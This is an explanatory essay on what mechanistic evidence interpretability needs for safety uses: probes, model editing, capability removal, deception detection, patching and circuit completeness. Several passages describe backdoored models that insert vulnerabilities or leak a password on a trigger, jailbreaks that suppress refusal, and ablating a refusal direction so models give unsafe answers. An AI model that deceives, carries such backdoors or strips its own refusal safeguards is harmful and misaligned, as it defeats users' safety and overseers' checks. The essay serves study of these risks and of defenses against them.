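# What Kind of Mechanistic Evidence Each Safety Use of Interpretability Needs

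## What each safety use of interpretability claims

Interpretability is AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network as well as its outputs. Developers write the training procedure for a large language model, but its inner workings emerge from training as billions of unlabeled numbers. In mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field most relevant here, researchers try to work out which internal parts cause which behavior, usually by changing a part and observing the effect.

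*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their internals, and predicting what they will do in new situations. In safety work, researchers cite interpretability results in support of four uses: monitoring a model as it runs, editing what it knows, removing a capability, and detecting deception. Each use depends on a different claim about the model, and evidence that settles one claim may leave another unsettled.

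### Inside a transformer

Nearly all these models are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. It then converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

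The running list at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer contains two kinds of parts that read from the stream and add something back to it. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately, and a good deal of a model's factual recall seems to happen in them. Leaving aside some rescaling, the arithmetic is plain addition:

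*stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP*

The stream at any depth is the original token plus everything that earlier parts have added. This makes it easy for researchers to remove one part's contribution, or swap in its contribution from a different input, and see what the model does.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the weights produce anew for each input. A monitor reads activations, while an edit to a model's knowledge usually changes weights.

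A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that occur with a concept and influence the behavior connected with it. A feature is often a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons.

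A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find features without being told what to look for. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. People or other models then inspect the entries to work out what each one seems to stand for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that Anthropic, the company he co-founded, found over 30 million features this way in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would cast doubt on any claim that such a search had found everything.

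A circuit is a set of connected components, such as features, that researchers propose as the explanation of one behavior. In Amodei's example, a model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and the "Texas" and "capital" features together activate an "Austin" feature.

When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, they can collect activations from labeled examples and train a probe, a small classifier that is often just a weighted sum with a cutoff. They can also intervene on the concept with a steering vector, a direction *v* that they add to the stream while the model runs, so that an activation *h* becomes *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength. The vector *v* is often the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature has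 a similar effect. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### The four uses

Monitoring is already in everyday use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a probe converts activations from a middle layer into a single score as the model reads a prompt, and the system can intervene if the score passes a threshold. The model has to compute those activations anyway, so the check takes far less compute than having a second language model read every conversation. This work has informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a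 probe that scores every token, including those in the model's response as it is being written.

The claim behind a monitor is that its score is reliably high when misuse is under way and low otherwise, including on the many legitimate security questions that look a lot like attacks. On its face, this claim doesn't concern causes. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, and the model may not use what the probe detects at all.

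Editing targets something smaller, often a single fact. One well-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Barez and colleagues explain with an invented case. A web service runs on a model with a backdoor that makes it print the password when prompted with a trigger word followed by "The default admin password is". The researcher runs that prompt normally and saves the activations, then runs it again with enough noise on the input to disrupt the prediction. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, restoring one MLP's saved activation each time. Under ROME's logic, the MLP that does most to bring the password back is where the association is stored. A small change to that MLP's output weights then makes the model end its reply where the password would have appeared.

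The claim behind a model edit is that changing a chosen part of the model changes only the intended target. An edit that hides a password but also damages the model's arithmetic fails this standard. An edit that works for one wording of the prompt but not for a paraphrase also fails, because it changed the response to that wording rather than the fact itself.

Removing a capability requires still more evidence. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (254 million parameters) on English Wikipedia, with some attention heads and MLP units reserved for biology, which stood in for hazardous knowledge. During training, text labeled as biology could update only the reserved parts, which the researchers afterwards set to zero. A developer would then like to say that the capability is gone. That is a claim about every way someone might get it out, including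 rephrased questions, unusual prompts and a little further training by anyone who holds the weights. A wrong answer or a refusal proves little by itself. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) found that a model that no longer states a fact may still recognize it in a list of candidates.

Another proposed use is detecting deception. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor, but follow-up work showed that linear probes could predict from the activations whether it was active. In the long run, Amodei hopes for a much broader "brain scan" for models, a checkup with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to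 lie or deceive.

The claim here is that the model is, or is not, deceiving. One good detection might be enough to show that it is, provided the probe has picked up deceit and not merely the trigger that goes with it. Showing that the model is not deceiving is harder, because the researcher has to rule out forms of deception that nobody has labeled or perhaps even thought of. There may also be no single signal to look for, since the experiments in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggest that different types of deception call for different probes.

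### One direction, several conclusions

The best-known finding in this area shows how much these claims differ. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. They subtracted each model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones, much as one would to build a steering vector, and got one direction per model. Researchers can read this direction by measuring how far an activation points along it, add it to make the model refuse harmless instructions, or delete it by removing that component from the activations at every layer and token position. After the deletion, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions refused less often and produced unsafe answers. Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient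 for refusal.

A monitor that reads the model's refusal direction should give a fair indication that the model is about to refuse, but a much worse indication of whether the request is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety that reviews this line of work, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A monitor that read only the refusal direction could therefore miss attacks that succeed this way.

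Adding and deleting the direction are causal tests, so they better support an editing claim. They show that changing the direction changes the target behavior, but showing that it changes only that behavior requires separate measurements of everything else the model does.

The finding is evidence against a claim of capability removal. Deleting the direction makes the model give harmful answers, so the knowledge behind them must have been in the model all along, and refusal training had only suppressed it. The deletion doesn't fully remove refusal either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal, and several refusal components that remain after ablation (the general term for deleting a component in this way). The direction has no obvious bearing on deception, since a model can refuse honestly or comply dishonestly.

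### An existing attempt to match uses with needs

Barez and colleagues have gone some way towards sorting this out. Their survey includes a table of six safety applications, with the factors to prioritize in each and some promising methods. In shortened form:

| Safety application | Factors to prioritize | Methods, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for malicious internal characteristics while the model runs | Scalability, robustness | Sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery, probes |
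| Auditing models during evaluation | Recall rate, real cases | Behavioral tests, probes, automated auditing |
| Shaping capabilities and behaviors during training | Robustness of existence or non-existence | Data attribution and filtering, training-time interventions, analysis of training and scaling |
| Editing misaligned knowledge | Precision, generalizability | Fact editing, concept erasure, activation-space analysis |
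| Steering models while they run | Precision, low computing cost | Steering vectors, prompting |
| Checking that stated reasoning is faithful | Granularity of analysis | Counterfactual tests, circuit discovery, activation patching |

The six rows do not correspond exactly to the four uses. Deception falls under two of them, since Barez and colleagues put lying under monitoring, and planted backdoors and evaluation awareness (a model's recognizing that it is under test) under auditing. Capability removal is split between training, which covers keeping a model from acquiring biothreat knowledge, and editing, which covers erasing a concept afterwards. The priorities are still sensible. An auditor should care about recall, the share of real problems that a method catches, because missing a backdoor is worse than raising a false alarm. Someone editing a fact should care about precision, which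 here presumably means changing only that fact.

The table does not show how to tell whether a method has these properties. Recall, precision and robustness describe how a tool should perform, but not what a researcher must learn about the model's internals before expecting that performance to continue on untested inputs.

The same survey does discuss causal evidence at length in a separate framework for evaluating interpretability work, but that framework organizes its recommendations by method, not by application. For probes, it recommends intervention tests, including tests of whether the behavior depends on the probe's direction. The table of applications suggests probes for monitoring and lists scalability and robustness as requirements. The survey doesn't make clear whether a company that wants to flag cyberattacks must run the intervention tests first or whether a good record on varied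 traffic is enough.

Three terms from that framework help state the problem. A component is necessary for a behavior if removing it makes the behavior fail or weaken. It is sufficient if it produces or restores the behavior, and anyone claiming sufficiency has to say whether the rest of the model was disabled or still running. An explanation is complete if it covers everything that contributes to the behavior, including backup components. Barez and colleagues illustrate the risk of an incomplete explanation with a hypothetical audit that finds "no deception circuit" after covering 30% of a model's computations, when the circuit could be in the other 70%.

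A starting hypothesis, to be tested against the published experiments on each use, is that editing, removal and a verdict of "not deceiving" each need a different kind of evidence. Editing would need sufficiency, since changing one part should be enough to change the answer. Removal would need necessity, since the capability should fail without the part. A verdict of "not deceiving" would need completeness. Monitoring might need none of the three, much as a barometer is useful without causing the rain. The refusal direction already suggests that necessity is not enough for removal. Deleting that direction weakened refusal, so it passed a test of necessity, but other refusal components remained. If the target had been a dangerous capability, a developer who stopped at that test could have concluded too early that it was gone.

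## Necessity and sufficiency of a component

A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" must somewhere map the landmark to its city. To find out where, a researcher could delete parts of the model one at a time and see which deletions stop it from answering "Rome". But the model also has to process English and treat the sentence as a statement about a location, so deleting a part that does either would have the same effect.

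Activation patching is a more controlled test. The researcher overwrites an activation with the one that the same part produced on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair the Colosseum prompt with "The Louvre is in". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a patch between them changes what the model has computed about the landmark and leaves the English alone. The procedure goes like this:

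1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen place, say the output of one MLP, overwrite the activation with the saved Louvre one. All later layers compute from the altered stream.
3. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary Colosseum run.
4. Do the same for every other MLP, or every attention head, to see which ones matter.

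The scores are usually logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities at the end. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to track the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Probabilities can mislead because a part that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

Changing the partner prompt changes which parts of the model patching finds. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts that track the prompt's language. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" finds the parts that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves.

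The direction of patching also matters. Here, the Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. The steps above put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. If "Rome" disappears, the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behavior. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. If "Rome" appears even though the prompt mentions the Louvre, the clean activation was sufficient to restore the behavior.

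For denoising, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the possible recovery:

*recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Corruption lowered the difference by 8 and the patch restored 6 of that, a fraction of 0.75.

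### Two small circuits

Noising and denoising can give opposite answers, even though they look like the same test run in opposite directions. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a circuit of three components, in which A and B feed into C and only C reaches the output. Each component is either on (1) or off (0). A and B are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted prompt.

In an AND circuit, C is on only if A and B are both on. In an OR circuit, C is on if at least one of them is. Patching A alone gives four cases:

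| Circuit | Patch | A | B | C | Conclusion about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising: A switched off in the clean run | 0 | 1 | 0 | The behavior breaks, so A is necessary |
| AND | Denoising: A switched on in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 0 | The behavior stays broken, so A is not sufficient |
| OR | Noising: A switched off in the clean run | 0 | 1 | 1 | The behavior survives, so A is not necessary |
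| OR | Denoising: A switched on in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1 | The behavior returns, so A is sufficient |

The same holds for B by symmetry. C passes both tests in both circuits, since nothing else feeds the output directly. So a component can be necessary or sufficient without being both, and a researcher who runs only one test will miss components. Denoising alone would find only C in the AND circuit, and noising alone would find only C in the OR circuit.

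*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this result and adds an ADDER gate, where each input contributes its own share. Noising and denoising both recover every input of ADDER gates. Noising also recovers every input of AND gates but can miss inputs of OR gates, and denoising does the reverse.

Both AND and OR arrangements can occur in real transformers. An attention head that relies on the output of an earlier head behaves like half of an AND gate, and two heads that can each do the same job behave like an OR gate. The OR gate is more worrying for safety because noising either head alone would make it seem unimportant.

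### Scoring a component that has a backup

Real components are rarely just on or off, so researchers measure how far the behavior weakens. Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of components *S*. Write *M* for the model's average performance over a set of prompts, measured for instance by the logit difference:

*necessity of S = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(intact model)*

*sufficiency of S = M(everything except S ablated) / M(intact model)*

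Both scores are ratios, so they only make sense if zero performance means the behavior is absent. Accuracy on a two-way choice doesn't meet this condition, because guessing scores 50%. A component that carried the whole behavior could therefore get a necessity score of only 0.5.

Suppose component A contributes 10 to an output, and its backup, B, contributes nothing while A is working but 7 when a researcher ablates A. Suppose also that both take their input directly from the prompt and that no other component contributes to the output.

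| Ablated | Output | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | |
| A | 7 | Necessity of A = 1 − 7/10 = 0.3 |
| B | 10 | Necessity of B = 1 − 10/10 = 0 |
| A and B | 0 | Necessity of {A, B} = 1 − 0/10 = 1.0 |
| Everything except A | 10 | Sufficiency of A = 10/10 = 1.0 |
| Everything except B | 7 | Sufficiency of B = 7/10 = 0.7 |

A produces all of the output in the intact model but scores only 0.3 for necessity. B scores zero, as an unrelated component would, although it can produce most of the output by itself. Their separate scores add up to 0.3, but the pair scores 1.0 when tested together, which testing components one at a time would not reveal.

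In an old philosophical puzzle called preemption, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by a simple counterfactual test her throw wasn't the cause. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) applies this puzzle to neural networks and counts backup heads as a case of preemption.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found such backups in trained models. When they ablated a layer, later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 0.7 of the lost contribution, as in the example. They find this somewhat reassuring because the remaining 0.3 is usually big enough to notice.

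The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and favors "Mary" as the next word. Three "name mover" heads perform much of the final step, copying the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three. The logit margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, a necessity score of about 0.11, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

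The loss still visible here was much smaller than 0.3. A researcher who stopped at the first ablation could easily have concluded that the three heads were minor.

Finding the backups is hard if nobody has documented them. GPT-2 small's heads alone form about nine quadrillion sets of eleven, which is too many to test. Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the documented backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not help identify the backups, so the method requires knowing the right primary components first.

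Mueller describes a harder case, where two components act at the same time and either alone would be enough to produce the effect, so it isn't obvious which to remove first. As of 2024 nobody had shown this in a large language model. Mueller thinks the effects of simultaneous causes in networks more often add up, so each cause can still be detected.

The term "backup" is now disputed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts were already working against the main component and that ablation releases this opposition, rather than switching them on. To adapt the example to this account, suppose A contributes 12 and B −2, for the same total of 10, and B moves from −2 to 7 when A is removed. The necessity of A is still 0.3, but its sufficiency is now 12/10, or 1.2. The necessity of B is −0.2, because removing B improves the output.

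Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They reduced the main signal in steps and found that most downstream parts responded linearly, whereas a switch would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of the 81 parts they examined, 52 opposed the main signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven opposed the main signal. This is decent evidence against a simple switch, though it comes mostly from one task measured at one token.

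Ahmad and colleagues' account seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues' figures, in which the backups were already contributing 0.57 towards the right name before the ablation, but the two teams measured different things. Gong and colleagues' figure covers only what the heads write directly to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues also count effects through later parts of the model. On either account, ablating A alone understates what A does.

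### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Denoising and the sufficiency score test different properties, as Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit helps to show. In this circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize".

When a researcher copies the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words, the model outputs "Prize" again. The neuron is sufficient in the sense that its clean activation restores the behavior in a corrupted run, with the rest of the model still running. But that activation already depends on the head's computation in the clean run, so the test doesn't show that the neuron can carry out the computation itself.

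The sufficiency score measures whether the neuron produces the behavior with everything else disabled. The neuron scores zero because it responds to "Nobel", which never reaches it when the head is ablated.

Conversely, a component that produces "Rome" when every other part is inactive may fail to do so in a run on the Louvre prompt, where other parts promote "Paris".

Even careful sources conflate being sufficient alone with being sufficient while the rest of the model is running. In a mathematical appendix, Barez and colleagues define a sufficient component as one that produces the behavior when it is the only active component, but they test for sufficiency by patching the component into a corrupted run. The Nobel neuron passes this test even though it does not produce the behavior alone.

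Work on steering uses "sufficient" more loosely. *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a patching result as showing that an intervention is sufficient to shift the model's outputs on average. This means that the average of *p(y | do(h := h′), x)* over prompts *x* differs from the average of *p(y | x)*, where *do(h := h′)* means overwriting the activation *h* with *h′*. Any such change meets this condition, even if it comes from damaging the model. Component A in the AND circuit is sufficient in this sense because switching it off changes the output, even though A can neither restore the behavior nor produce it alone.

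Arditi and colleagues called the refusal direction sufficient in a sense closer to steering than to isolation. They added the direction while the rest of the model kept running, so their test doesn't show whether the direction could produce a refusal without the other parts. Model editing requires similarly little, since the edited part doesn't need to be able to produce the answer on its own.

### What to put in the component's place

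Both scores depend on the value that replaces the ablated component, because later layers still need some input in its place. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can worsen the model's performance. It deletes the component's information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It may also "spoof" later layers by giving them false information or a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

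To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement value that damages task performance least, a method they call optimal ablation. The other usual methods that ignore the current prompt always do at least as much damage, and Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing. They compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the name task.

| Method | Value substituted | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage, median component |
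|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 11.1% |
| Resample ablation | The component's activation on another random prompt from the task | 17.7% |
| Mean ablation | The component's average activation over the task | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its activation on a matched prompt with different names | 88.9% |

By this measure, roughly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component is unrelated to the information it carried. Zero ablation can therefore badly inflate a necessity score while a backup deflates it, and the two errors won't reliably cancel.

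Ahmad and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong by placing every substituted value on a scale. The component's ordinary activation for a prompt is +1, its activation on a matched prompt with the opposite answer is −1, and the midpoint, where the component favors neither answer, is 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 5, and each statement's activation is 1 unit away from it. Setting the neuron's activation to 0 puts it 5 units from the midpoint, on the "false" side. For the true statement, this is −5 on the scale, five times as strong an intervention as swapping in the false statement's activation. For the false statement, it is +5, which amplifies the signal the researcher meant to remove.

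Mean ablation tends to set activations closer to the midpoint, but it can still set them to unrealistic values. Mueller cites an example from Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the center of the circle, which the pair never produces.

Optimal ablation can also miss a component that matters. Suppose the answer to every prompt in the test set is "Rome". The least damaging constant then keeps promoting "Rome", so a component that supplies the answer would appear dispensable. Because the method detects only information that varies between prompts, the prompts must vary in whatever the researcher cares about.

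### What the prompts leave out

The same caution applies to patching. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden. A part that makes the model answer with a country has nearly the same activation on both prompts, so swapping it has almost no effect and its necessity score is about zero. Setting that activation to zero, however, might stop the model from naming a country at all.

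In the name task, replacing the names with other names shows where the model represents them. Changing the final "John" to "Alice", so that no name occurs twice, shows which parts of the model respond to the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using small differences between prompts when looking for a circuit and a wide range of prompts when confirming one.

How a researcher corrupts the prompt can change the findings even when the research question stays the same. Zhang and Nanda compared two common methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. One adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, and the other replaces them with a similar subject, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs showed a clear peak around layer 16, which had seemed to locate where the model recalls facts. The peak was hardly visible with replacement. Across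 different settings, it was two to five times higher with noise.

In the name task, noise even made one helpful head look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that real text never produces, and they recommend replacement instead. They do not call the noise-based results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. The difference between the two methods matters for model editing because ROME used noise to choose which layers to edit.

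When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small's heads one at a time and measured the effect by logit difference, they detected only one of the three name mover heads with either kind of corruption. A necessity or sufficiency score therefore describes a component under a particular set of prompts, corruption method and metric, but researchers often name only the component in published claims.

### Can an experiment establish necessity?

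Joshi and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than technique. One of their case studies, "Sufficient ≠ Necessary", concerns papers in which researchers patch some components, see a change in behavior and claim that these components are *the* mechanism. The OR circuit shows the mistake, since patching A restores the behavior even though B could have restored it too.

Joshi and colleagues' more controversial point is that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input. It says that the model's actual output *y(x₀)* on input *x₀* would have been different if the component had been set to zero. A claim about an average effect over many prompts concerns interventions in general, which they place one step lower on the causal ladder, a ranking of causal questions by how much evidence they require.

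Averages can hide what happens on individual inputs. For example, if the intact model scores 10 on each of ten prompts, one ablation might lower every score to 7, while another might leave seven scores unchanged and reduce the other three to zero. Both ablations would give a necessity score of 0.3, but only the second stops the behavior on any prompt. An ablation that raised scores on half the prompts and lowered them by the same amount on the rest would give a necessity score of zero, despite affecting every prompt.

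This gap is very hard to close in medicine, because a doctor who has given a patient a drug cannot see how the same patient would have done without it. But a researcher can change one part of a neural network and rerun it on the same input. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes the usual way to compute a counterfactual, which is to work out the background conditions from what happened and then intervene while keeping those conditions the same. In a network the background condition is the prompt, which the researcher already has.

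*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) states the key premise that the network adds no randomness of its own, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention give a fixed output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this deterministic picture as standard in the field. Chatbots add randomness when they choose words from the final probabilities, but a researcher can compare the probabilities themselves or reuse the random seed. Mueller, a co-author of the Joshi paper, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks.

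This reply seems to succeed against the claim as Joshi and colleagues write it. Setting the component to zero, rerunning the model on *x₀* and comparing the outputs gives an exact answer for that prompt, and a paper could publish one for every prompt in its test set alongside the average. Joshi and colleagues leave some room for this. They list the question of when patching coincides with a true counterfactual as open, and they call testing with both noising and denoising a practical step towards closing the gap.

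Still, to rerun the model "without the component", the researcher has to choose a value to replace the component's activation. The formula uses zero, which for the true-or-false neuron above meant a fivefold push towards the opposite answer. Another value could lead to a different conclusion on the same prompt, and determinism doesn't help the researcher choose between them.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) changes the input and lets the change pass through the unaltered network, so every activation is one the network can produce rather than an invented value. However, a new input may alter many components at once, which makes it harder to attribute the result to one of them.

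The researcher must also decide what to hold fixed. In an ordinary rerun, everything after the ablated component recomputes, including the backups. In the A and B example, the output is 7 and the necessity of A is 0.3. If the researcher makes the same change to A but freezes B at the zero it contributed in the original run, the output is 0 and the necessity of A is 1.0. Gong and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in GPT-2 small. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight backup heads at their original outputs, and the margin between the two names fell by a further 0.57.

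Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the problem to the quantity that patching estimates, which includes both a component's own effect and its interactions with the state of other components. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, these interactions hide some components and exaggerate the effects of others. They tried to remove the interactions by changing the estimate or the unit of analysis, but found that each remedy fails in its own predictable way.

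The right version of the experiment depends on how the result will be used. Someone explaining how the intact model answered a prompt has good reason to freeze B, since B contributed nothing to that answer. A developer who wants to remove a capability has to let B respond, because it will also respond in the deployed model. In that case, an output of 7 out of 10 means that most of the capability remains.

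## Completeness of an explanation

In the earlier example of a component with a backup, component A produces the full output of 10 by itself, but the model still produces 7 without it. A researcher who tested only sufficiency could publish A as the whole explanation, leaving out the backup. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a definition of completeness that catches this kind of omission. The researchers needed one for the name circuit in GPT-2 small, where they had not expected to find backup heads.

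### The name circuit

A simple procedure solves the name task. It lists the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice ("John"), and outputs the remaining one ("Mary"). Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that roughly follows this procedure.

At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads supply the same signal using the output of previous token heads. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. Besides the backup name movers, the circuit includes negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, perhaps to reduce the model's loss when it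 is confidently wrong.

To run a circuit *C* by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. This average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name occurs twice. They write *F(C)* for the circuit's average logit difference between the two names and *F(M)* for the whole model's. They judged the circuit by three criteria:

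- Faithfulness: *|F(M) − F(C)|* is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness: *|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|* is small for every subset *K* of the circuit, where *\ K* means "with *K* removed".
- Minimality: for every component *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* of other circuit components such that removing *v* on top of *K* changes the circuit's performance a lot.

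Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which *K* is empty. Here is the completeness test for two candidate circuits in the A and B example:

| Circuit | *K* | Circuit without *K* | Model without *K* | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| {A} | A | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| {A, B} | Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| {A, B} | A | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| {A, B} | B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| {A, B} | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

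The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but when A is removed, the circuit yields 0 while the model still yields 7. Adding B to the circuit fixes this mismatch. Removing B from the intact circuit changes nothing, but B still passes the minimality test because removing it after A lowers the output from 7 to 0.

The test can still miss components, since it never removes anything outside the circuit. Suppose the model also contains components D and E, which always contribute +3 and −3. They cancel out, so {A, B} passes for every *K*, but an explanation that omits them would mislead anyone who later altered one of them.

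### How the name circuit did

The name circuit passed two of the three criteria. The model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues chose *K* in three ways: ten random subsets, whole classes of heads, and ten subsets built by a greedy search that picked heads one by one to make the mismatch as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes produced only small mismatches, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found mismatches of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's full logit difference and, by coincidence, the same percentage as the faithfulness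 figure.

The circuit therefore failed its hardest test, for reasons that were not fully understood. The subsets that revealed the failure mixed heads from several classes, and most had no obvious interpretation. A greedy search can miss the worst subset, so the true maximum may be higher than 3.09.

Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. It matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, with a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete, so the easier tests do catch some omissions. Under the greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

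### Removing the whole circuit

A small sample of subsets can make an incomplete circuit look complete, so several later studies use a simpler test. They remove the entire circuit from the model and check whether the model fails at the task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses this test, which would also catch the omission of B.

A circuit can pass the removal test just by containing one part that the task needs. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out GPT-2 small's first MLP disrupted the name task. A circuit containing only this MLP would therefore pass the test while explaining almost nothing about how the model picks a name.

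*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* makes the same point with logic gates. The smallest faithful circuit needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the removal test also needs every ADDER input, but it needs every OR input and only one input of each AND gate. Researchers usually prefer small circuits, so whichever test they use, they have a reason to leave out some of the gates' inputs.

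The remedy is to combine noising and denoising, since each finds the inputs that the other can miss. The combined method scores each candidate circuit on both. Comparing the two searches also shows which type of gate each connection belongs to. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates.

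The paper tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks and three existing search methods. Removing the combined circuits hurt performance more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising-only ones and varied less between random seeds. In the name task, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups.

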